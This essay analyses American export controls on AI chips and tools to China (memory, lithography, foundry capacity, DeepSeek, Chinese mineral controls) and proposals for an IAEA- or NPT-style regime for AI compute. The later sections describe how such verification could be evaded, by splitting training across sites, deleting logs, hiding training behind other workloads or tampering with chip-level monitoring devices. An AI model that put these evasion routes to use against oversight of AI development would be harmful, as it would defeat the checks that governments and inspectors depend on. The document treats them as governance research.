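Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before the American ban took effect. Epoch expects this stock to run out in 2026. The main domestic alternative is HBM from CXMT, now the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary DRAM. CXMT was not yet producing HBM in volume in late November, but it has sent samples of HBM3E, a recent generation, to several Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of the year. Only 20 to 30 percent of its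 HBM3E works, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and in tests it performed more like the previous generation. Four Chinese designers, including Huawei and Cambricon, raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 percent in September, CNews reported, citing Reuters.

### Machines bought and machines built

China's stock of immersion DUV machines is much larger than its stock of HBM. Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* describes a September 2026 report by the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank. CTS estimates that Chinese-owned factories had imported 343 of the machines from ASML by early 2026, including any since retired. About 270 were the NXT:1980i, which can make 7-nanometre chips. The factories bought about 179 of that model in 2024 and 2025 for more than $13 billion. The Dutch government approved many sales of the model even after it began requiring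 licences for them.

Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* finds the total plausible but notes that nobody can reconstruct the yearly figures from ASML's accounts. The accounts show that China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Some buyers may have stocked up and then stopped buying. China also can't rely on the stockpile alone, because the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML itself. The MATCH Act would restrict servicing for this reason.

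China has begun to build its own immersion lithography machines. *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the Shanghai manufacturer Yuliangsheng hopes to finish up to 12 by the end of 2026, and that a state-owned company apparently linked to it plans 20 by the end of 2027. ASML sold 131 in 2025. Chinese factories have shown less interest in the domestic machines than in ASML's, and the two big memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled ASML's.

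*China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* (Jacobs) summarises a Reuters investigation of a prototype EUV machine in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen. A team that included former ASML engineers finished the prototype in early 2025, partly with components from old ASML equipment. It fills almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

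A working prototype is far from a machine that a factory can use every day. ASML's demonstration equipment had a light source of about 10 watts in 2007, and the company introduced the 250-watt sources it needed for commercial production only in 2018 and 2019. In autumn 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited but did not switch on a source that it said produced 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company seems to measure power where the light is generated, not further along as ASML does, and needs three to five more years to bring the source to market.

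Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, said China might demonstrate an EUV machine once but was unlikely to have one for mass production within a decade. He pointed out that Nikon and Canon, which used to dominate lithography, never developed one for mass production (The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*). China has some advantages over them, since it knows the method works and can take apart ASML's old machines. Pakistan had a similar head start from Urenco's centrifuge designs and still needed most of a decade.

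### Which shortage matters most

Analysts disagree about which bottleneck is tightest. Epoch says it is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, say it is the foundry. Fedasiuk and Torres consider logic chips the most consequential bottleneck and the hardest to replace.

A rough calculation favours Epoch's answer for Huawei in 2026. About 140 of the Ascend 950's silicon pieces fit on a standard wafer. At a yield of 35 percent, about 50 work, enough for 25 chips at two pieces each. Huawei would need 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month, to make 1.5 million chips. Even at a yield of 20 percent it would need fewer than 9,000 a month, while UDN estimates that China produced about 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. Lithography machines are not the limit either. CTS estimates that one NXT:1980i could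 support more than 100,000 Ascend 910Cs a year if the factory had all the other equipment it needed, so a few dozen machines would cover Huawei's whole production.

SMIC keeps its yields secret, and it must also make phone chips and supply Huawei's competitors. Smaller designers may well have more trouble getting SMIC capacity than Huawei does. But Huawei built half of its 2026 chips around slower memory, which makes little sense unless high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was scarcer than SMIC's capacity.

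High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's AI chips for now, but that will probably change, because the lack of EUV machines will last longer. Epoch expects that in 2026 Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from domestic supply, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as CXMT expands. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 to 9 times. That advantage comes largely from denser transistors, which depend on EUV. Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking two layers of logic, using bonding machines that export controls mostly do not cover, but it does not plan an Ascend chip of this kind until 2030.

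### Do the controls speed up substitution?

Managers at Nvidia and ASML argue that export restrictions create the competitors they are meant to prevent. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2026 that the company's share of China's market for AI processors had fallen to zero. According to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, ASML's finance chief has said that the MATCH Act would push China to build its own tools. ITIF makes the same argument about chips, though it supports controls on tools.

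SMIC's accounts provide the best evidence for this view. The company used 68 percent of its capacity in early 2023 and 93.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, when it could not meet demand and was raising prices. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* attributes most of the change to export controls, which left Chinese AI companies without access to TSMC. In a June survey, 60 Chinese technology executives planned to spend 46 percent of their AI chip budgets on local products over the next year, up from 30 percent. Slow sales of Chinese lithography machines also fit this view, because Yuliangsheng would find customers more easily if ASML could not supply them.

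The main reply is that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway. Its 2014 chip plan predates the controls, and the "Made in China 2025" programme of 2015 set a target of sourcing 70 percent of core components and materials domestically. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the state's first attempt at a rival to ASML, dates from 2002. Despite twenty years of subsidies, it did not produce a competitive machine while Chinese factories could still buy Dutch ones.

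Controls on chips send customers and money to Huawei and SMIC, while controls on tools and memory limit what they can make with the money. As long as SMIC and CXMT cannot fill their existing orders, another customer adds little to their output. Higher profits do help them expand later. CXMT's profits reached 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, although much of that was due to a worldwide memory shortage.

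The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in November that industry observers consider China's shift to domestic suppliers irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls (Ma 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*). The newspaper has a political interest in that conclusion, but Beijing's conduct supports it. UDN reports that Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of the programme, told large companies that anyone who refused to use Chinese chips was a traitor.

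### What DeepSeek does and does not measure

Many people judge the controls by the quality of Chinese AI models. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed.

DeepSeek's hardware does not support that reading. The company said it had trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s, which the 2022 rule still allowed to be sold in China. If anything, this shows that the first threshold was too loose. DeepSeek also used its chips more efficiently than most, but American companies can adopt its published methods and apply them to many more chips.

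According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's V4 model of April 2026 was a success for Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that DeepSeek optimised V4 for Ascend and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access so that Huawei could tune its software. But running a finished model is easier than training one, so V4's performance on Ascend does not show that Chinese chips could have been used to train it.

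A good model can come from stockpiled, rented or smuggled chips, from better methods, or from training on a rival model's answers, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. The controls affect only some of these, and have more influence on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve. Prices, waiting lists and chip output are therefore better evidence of whether the controls work than the quality of Chinese models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that Chinese chips were only two years behind and that their one problem was too little production capacity, which he expected to last through 2028.

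### China's mineral controls

China also has chokepoints in the supply of some materials. It produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium, most of the refined germanium and about 90% of the refined rare earths. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and power chips, germanium in fibre optics and infrared lenses, and rare earths in strong magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking machines.

In July 2023, a few months after Japan and the Netherlands announced their tool controls, China said it would require export licences for gallium and germanium. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted HBM, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks some carmakers had to pause production for lack of magnets. The United States had meanwhile restricted sales of chip-design software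 to China. It lifted those restrictions in July in return for China's agreement to speed up its rare-earth licences.

That October China also claimed jurisdiction over some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or processing technology, much as the United States does for American technology under its foreign direct product rule. China suspended its rule for a year after the Chinese and American presidents met in South Korea.

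These chokepoints depend more on cost than on skill. Other countries have the ores, and factories can recover gallium from aluminium refining and germanium from zinc refining, but Chinese producers have sold so cheaply that competitors closed. After China interrupted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan financed a mine in Australia and a refinery in Malaysia. Its reliance on Chinese supply fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade. The Combined Development Trust's control of uranium ore weakened similarly once governments paid for prospecting. A buyer that starts now might need several years to replace most Chinese supply, which is long enough for China to use the threat of a cutoff in negotiations.

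### How long each lead lasts

A state that has mastered uranium enrichment keeps that ability for good. Bombing can destroy its plants, as in Iran, and a government can close them, as South Africa closed its weapons-grade plant in 1990, but the engineers still know how to build another. Enriched uranium does not become obsolete either, because a better centrifuge in another country does not increase the amount of uranium-235 a bomb needs.

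SMIC will keep its ability to make 7-nanometre chips, but the value of that ability depends on what others can make. Nvidia's H100 led the market in 2022 and is now two generations old. If Huawei matches the B200 in late 2028, American companies will have had chips that fast for four years and will be selling much faster ones. The United States can therefore keep its lead even if it fails to deny China one generation of chips, provided that Nvidia and TSMC keep improving and China does not get the tools for the next generation.

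Some of the military uses that BIS cited in its rules may need only a fixed amount of computing power, not a lead over other countries. Once Chinese factories can supply that amount, faster American chips will not take it away, and for those uses the loss of control is as permanent as the spread of enrichment technology.

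## Proposals to control AI chips as fissile material is controlled

So far, chip controls have worked mainly by refusing or licensing sales. Some researchers want governments to also require records, inspections and conditions for AI chips, as they do for uranium and plutonium. Calls for an "IAEA for AI" spread in mid-2023, when the UN secretary-general and several academics and companies took up the idea, but few explained how it would work. More detailed proposals followed.

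### What the proposals ask governments to do

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare training an AI model with enriching uranium. Both processes are long and expensive, and outsiders might be able to monitor them. How dangerous the result is depends on how far the process goes. In a footnote they match the parts:

| Enrichment | Training |
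|---|---|
| Uranium | Data |
| Centrifuge | AI chip |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre |
| Enriched uranium | Trained model |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, although its main diagram puts the chip in the place of yellowcake (unenriched uranium concentrate). Whether a chip is more like uranium or a centrifuge matters because governments keep accounts of uranium but restrict sales of centrifuges. The centrifuge is the better match, since training does not use up a chip. An inspector who counts a country's chips can learn what it could train, but not what it has already trained.

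Sastry and colleagues list options for controlling AI chips but disagree among themselves about which are desirable. Governments could keep an international registry of AI chips or require cloud companies to report large training runs. They could also limit how many chips an owner can link together, or use cryptographic locks so that a risky training run can start only if several parties approve it. These measures would exempt small-scale computing.

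Hendrycks and colleagues aim their controls more narrowly, at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. A seller would apply for a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits, and officials would verify that old chips were scrapped rather than secretly resold. They expect the United States and China to restrain each other by a different means, threatening to sabotage any AI project that seeks dominance.

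Belfield (2024) applies the nuclear model most fully, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He sees the October 2022 rules as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime and proposes two institutions to complete it. An International AI Agency would set standards for the largest training runs, check compliance and help share the benefits, much as the IAEA promotes and inspects nuclear energy. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state unless the agency had found it compliant.

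Belfield would start with a registry, which might need reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Random audits and security features on the chips would come next. Members would refuse chips to states outside the system only in the last phase, and he expects the whole process to take years or decades. As under the NSG's full-scope safeguards condition, a buyer would qualify by accepting inspection, whereas the present American rules mostly depend on where the buyer is based.

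Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also borrow from the NPT and the IAEA in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, but their regime is meant to make it possible to stop large training runs altogether. They propose a chip registry, production quotas and a cap on operations built into the hardware, and acknowledge that the hardware parts are not ready.

### How many chips make a dangerous quantity

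An inspection system needs a number that triggers concern, as 25 kg of uranium-235 does in safeguards. Several governments have used 10^26 operations of training as a threshold for closer scrutiny. Suppose that a developer wants to perform that many in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, on Nvidia's H100s. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In a large cluster, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 35 percent of that speed:

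operations per chip = 990 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^21

chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (2.7 × 10^21) ≈ 37,000

At 50 percent, the developer would need about 26,000 chips. A developer who could wait a year would need only about 9,000, even at 35 percent, whereas waiting does not reduce the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Newer chips also reduce the number. On Epoch AI's figures, the average Nvidia chip made in 2026 has the computing power of nearly four H100s, so about 9,500 of them could do the same work in 90 days.

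Governments use 10^26 as a rough proxy for risk. Unlike the 25 kg figure, it has no basis in physics, and no particular ability appears at that point. In 2024 Belfield described it as larger than any training run yet, but he also cited a projection that a run 2,000 times as large will be possible by 2030. If the threshold stays fixed, it will therefore cover more and more ordinary developers. Raising it will permit training runs that regulators once thought risky.

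Developers can also make models more capable with relatively little computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the original. A company could also train a large model in secret and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays under the computing limit.

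The 37,000 H100s needed for one prohibited run are about 0.2 percent of the world's AI computing power, which ChinaTalk puts at about 20 million H100-equivalents. A registry that lost track of that share could miss a whole run. The IAEA expects about the same accuracy from material accounts at a single enrichment plant. Chips are easier to count than gas because each has a serial number, but a registry would have to follow them through thousands of owners. By Epoch's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for about eighteen such runs at once. Defenders of today's controls can tolerate that much smuggling if China still has far fewer chips than it wants, but a treaty that prohibited even one run would have to prevent it.

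### Where chips and uranium differ

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips, unlike uranium and plutonium, give off no radiation for customs officers to detect. But a large data centre is probably easier to find than a small centrifuge plant. At about 700 watts each, 37,000 H100s draw some 26 megawatts, not counting cooling, and infrared imaging can detect the heat from a distance.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Ansari notes that inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling or other heavy computing by electricity use alone. Software that also analyses network traffic and processor activity has identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on an operator who is trying to hide training. Once someone deletes the logs, a data centre keeps no trace comparable to the particles that inspectors can wipe from surfaces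 in an enrichment plant.

A developer could also split a training run among several sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and in one case the machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. These models are small, and it is unclear whether the method would work for the largest ones. If it does, inspectors could no longer rely on finding one large building.

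A more basic difference is that AI chips have no equivalent of civilian-grade fuel. Suppliers can sell low-enriched reactor fuel and still object to further enrichment, but the same H100 can run a model for customers and train a new one.

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that, for perhaps ten years, factories stop making chips that can train new models and make chips that can only run existing ones, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Some of the new chips would have an approved model's weights fixed in their circuits. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of the group, acknowledges that a small model trained on a single computer might go unnoticed. To go well beyond today's best models, however, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have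 to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else.

If these chips worked as planned, the permitted and forbidden uses would be almost as physically distinct as reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium. Governments would still have to watch the millions of training-capable chips already in use until their owners retired them. The American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

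Chips quickly become outdated, which seems to favour controls on them. Belfield argues that states cannot usefully stockpile chips because newer ones soon overtake them, so suppliers keep their influence over a buyer for as long as it wants to compete. This works if the aim is to keep a rival behind, but it does little against the terrorists whom Hendrycks and colleagues worry about. An H100 that still runs in 2030 will be as fast as it is now, and better training methods will probably get more out of it.

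Sastry and colleagues also cite a 2019 count that found between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the NSG controls. Some steps in making AI chips have only one supplier. Belfield infers that a chip agreement would need only a handful of governments: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of chip controls, because the NSG's dual-use goods include items such as valves and pumps. Enrichment services are a closer counterpart to EUV lithography, and four suppliers have most of the world's enrichment capacity. ASML's position is still stronger than theirs because it has a monopoly on EUV, the best way to print advanced chips. But other methods exist, as SMIC's 7-nanometre chips show.

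The analogy is weakest when it comes to copying. Sastry and colleagues observe that information about nuclear weapons has rarely been enough to build one, because a state with a bomb design still needs uranium. Once someone publishes or steals a model's weights, however, anyone with moderate skill can use the model without the chips that trained it, and running a model takes much less computing than training it. While 25 kg of uranium-235 is enough for about one bomb, a single copy of the weights can be duplicated for any number of people.

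Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments should act before the weights of powerful models become widely available. Hendrycks and colleagues would combine chip tracking with protection of weights against theft and safeguards within the models themselves. In the United States, however, BIS dropped its export control on weights in November 2026. Copying weights undermines controls aimed at terrorists more than controls aimed at China, because a government still needs a great many chips to serve hundreds of millions of users or run thousands of experiments.

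### Chips that do the inspector's work

An IAEA inspector can measure nuclear fuel without learning much about how to make it, but inspecting a training run might reveal its owner's most valuable secrets. Some researchers therefore want the chips to produce the evidence inspectors would need.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a design in which a small "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip inside a sealed case. The processor monitors the instructions and data going in and out, counts the operations, and signs a record with a secret key. If someone opens the case, the device erases its secrets or disables itself. A treaty body could add up a data centre's records to learn how much computing the owner had done, without seeing the model, and compare the total with the owner's declaration. The device could also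 enforce a limit by stopping unless it receives a new licence.

In another method, proof of training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. A checker then repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and sees whether the results match the saved copies.

Rival governments would have to trust the device. Beijing has already accused Nvidia of hiding a "backdoor" in the H20, and Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could design the processor together and justify each choice openly, or each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would shut down if the two processors disagreed.

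Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose thorough tests on a random sample, for example one device in a thousand. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63 percent

For the 37,000 chips in the earlier example, detection would be almost certain. But an attacker who wanted to extract a model from the system might need to alter only one device, and would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught. Like IAEA sampling, the test works best against someone who must cheat on a large scale.

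Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. These are some of the ratings:

| Readiness in 2026 | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspection, electricity monitoring, cloud companies' records |
| Near term | Chip registry, software-based location checks |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, off-switches |
| Speculative | Approval by several governments before a run can start |

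The ratings are one author's judgement from published work, and chipmakers may be further ahead in private. Still, most of the mechanisms that would replace inspectors are in the lower half of the ratings, which is a problem for treaty proposals. The H100, for example, already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and a hostile owner could interfere with them.

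Ansari cites estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips to reach users. A programme that began in 2026 would finish between about 2031 and 2034. Ansari thinks that by some point between 2032 and 2036, chipmaking may have spread too widely for a few governments to impose such hardware on everyone.

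Some of the disagreement about whether a treaty is verifiable comes from considering different tasks. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, interviewed Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI has assessed AI risks for the US government. Harris said that the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not exist today. Auditors could inspect a cooperative company now, but confirming that a rival power has no secret training run is much harder and requires hardware that does not yet exist.

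### What China would get in return

In return for a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, the NPT gave states peaceful nuclear technology, disarmament talks and some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs. The chip controls offer China nothing comparable. A state that accepts full-scope safeguards normally qualifies to buy a reactor, but under Sullivan's goal of "as large a lead as possible", there is no commitment China could make that would end the chip controls.

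Belfield acknowledges that critics might say his agreement, like the NPT, unfairly divides states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability from states that are not, and he expects countries such as Saudi Arabia to resent it. He replies that existing controls already shut China out, while his agreement would let it regain access if inspectors could verify its assurances.

But he also expects the inspecting agency to consist of American allies without China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese anger over the chip controls and fears of espionage. China would have to admit inspectors from a body in which it had no say. Its incentive has shrunk since he wrote, because Washington now licenses H200s for China without asking for any commitment about how Chinese companies train their models. Access to the newest chips would still have some value to China, but Beijing has restricted purchases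 even of the H200.

Supplier controls do not need the target's consent. CoCom offered the Soviet Union no bargain, and the present chip and tool controls can delay China whether or not it considers them fair. The proposals for an IAEA or an NPT for AI would need China's consent, because inspectors cannot enter a data centre there unless Beijing lets them.

The approach of Hendrycks and colleagues comes closer to an answer because it gives China its own reason to take part. Washington and Beijing both want to keep powerful AI from terrorists, much as Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons when they founded the London Club. China could then join as a supplier, and a system without China would miss more chips each year as Huawei's output grows. But the same registry would help Washington enforce its embargo, and Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the need for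 enforcement with a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China. Beijing would probably want the embargo relaxed before it helped to track chips.

The United States and China could also limit their own training and verify each other's compliance, so that China would get American restraint in return for its own. This would be closer to the US-Soviet arms-control treaties than to the NPT. Harris considers a formal treaty a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi Jinping to make a deal directly, but only after an AI accident has killed many people.

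The two governments would also have to agree on the danger. Experts still disagree about how much harm advanced AI might cause, whereas the effects of nuclear weapons were well known when diplomats drafted the NPT. Belfield hopes that independent tests of new models will settle some of this. Nuclear suppliers responded to events as well as forecasts, tightening their rules after India's nuclear test in 1974 and again after inspectors uncovered Iraq's weapons programme in 1991.
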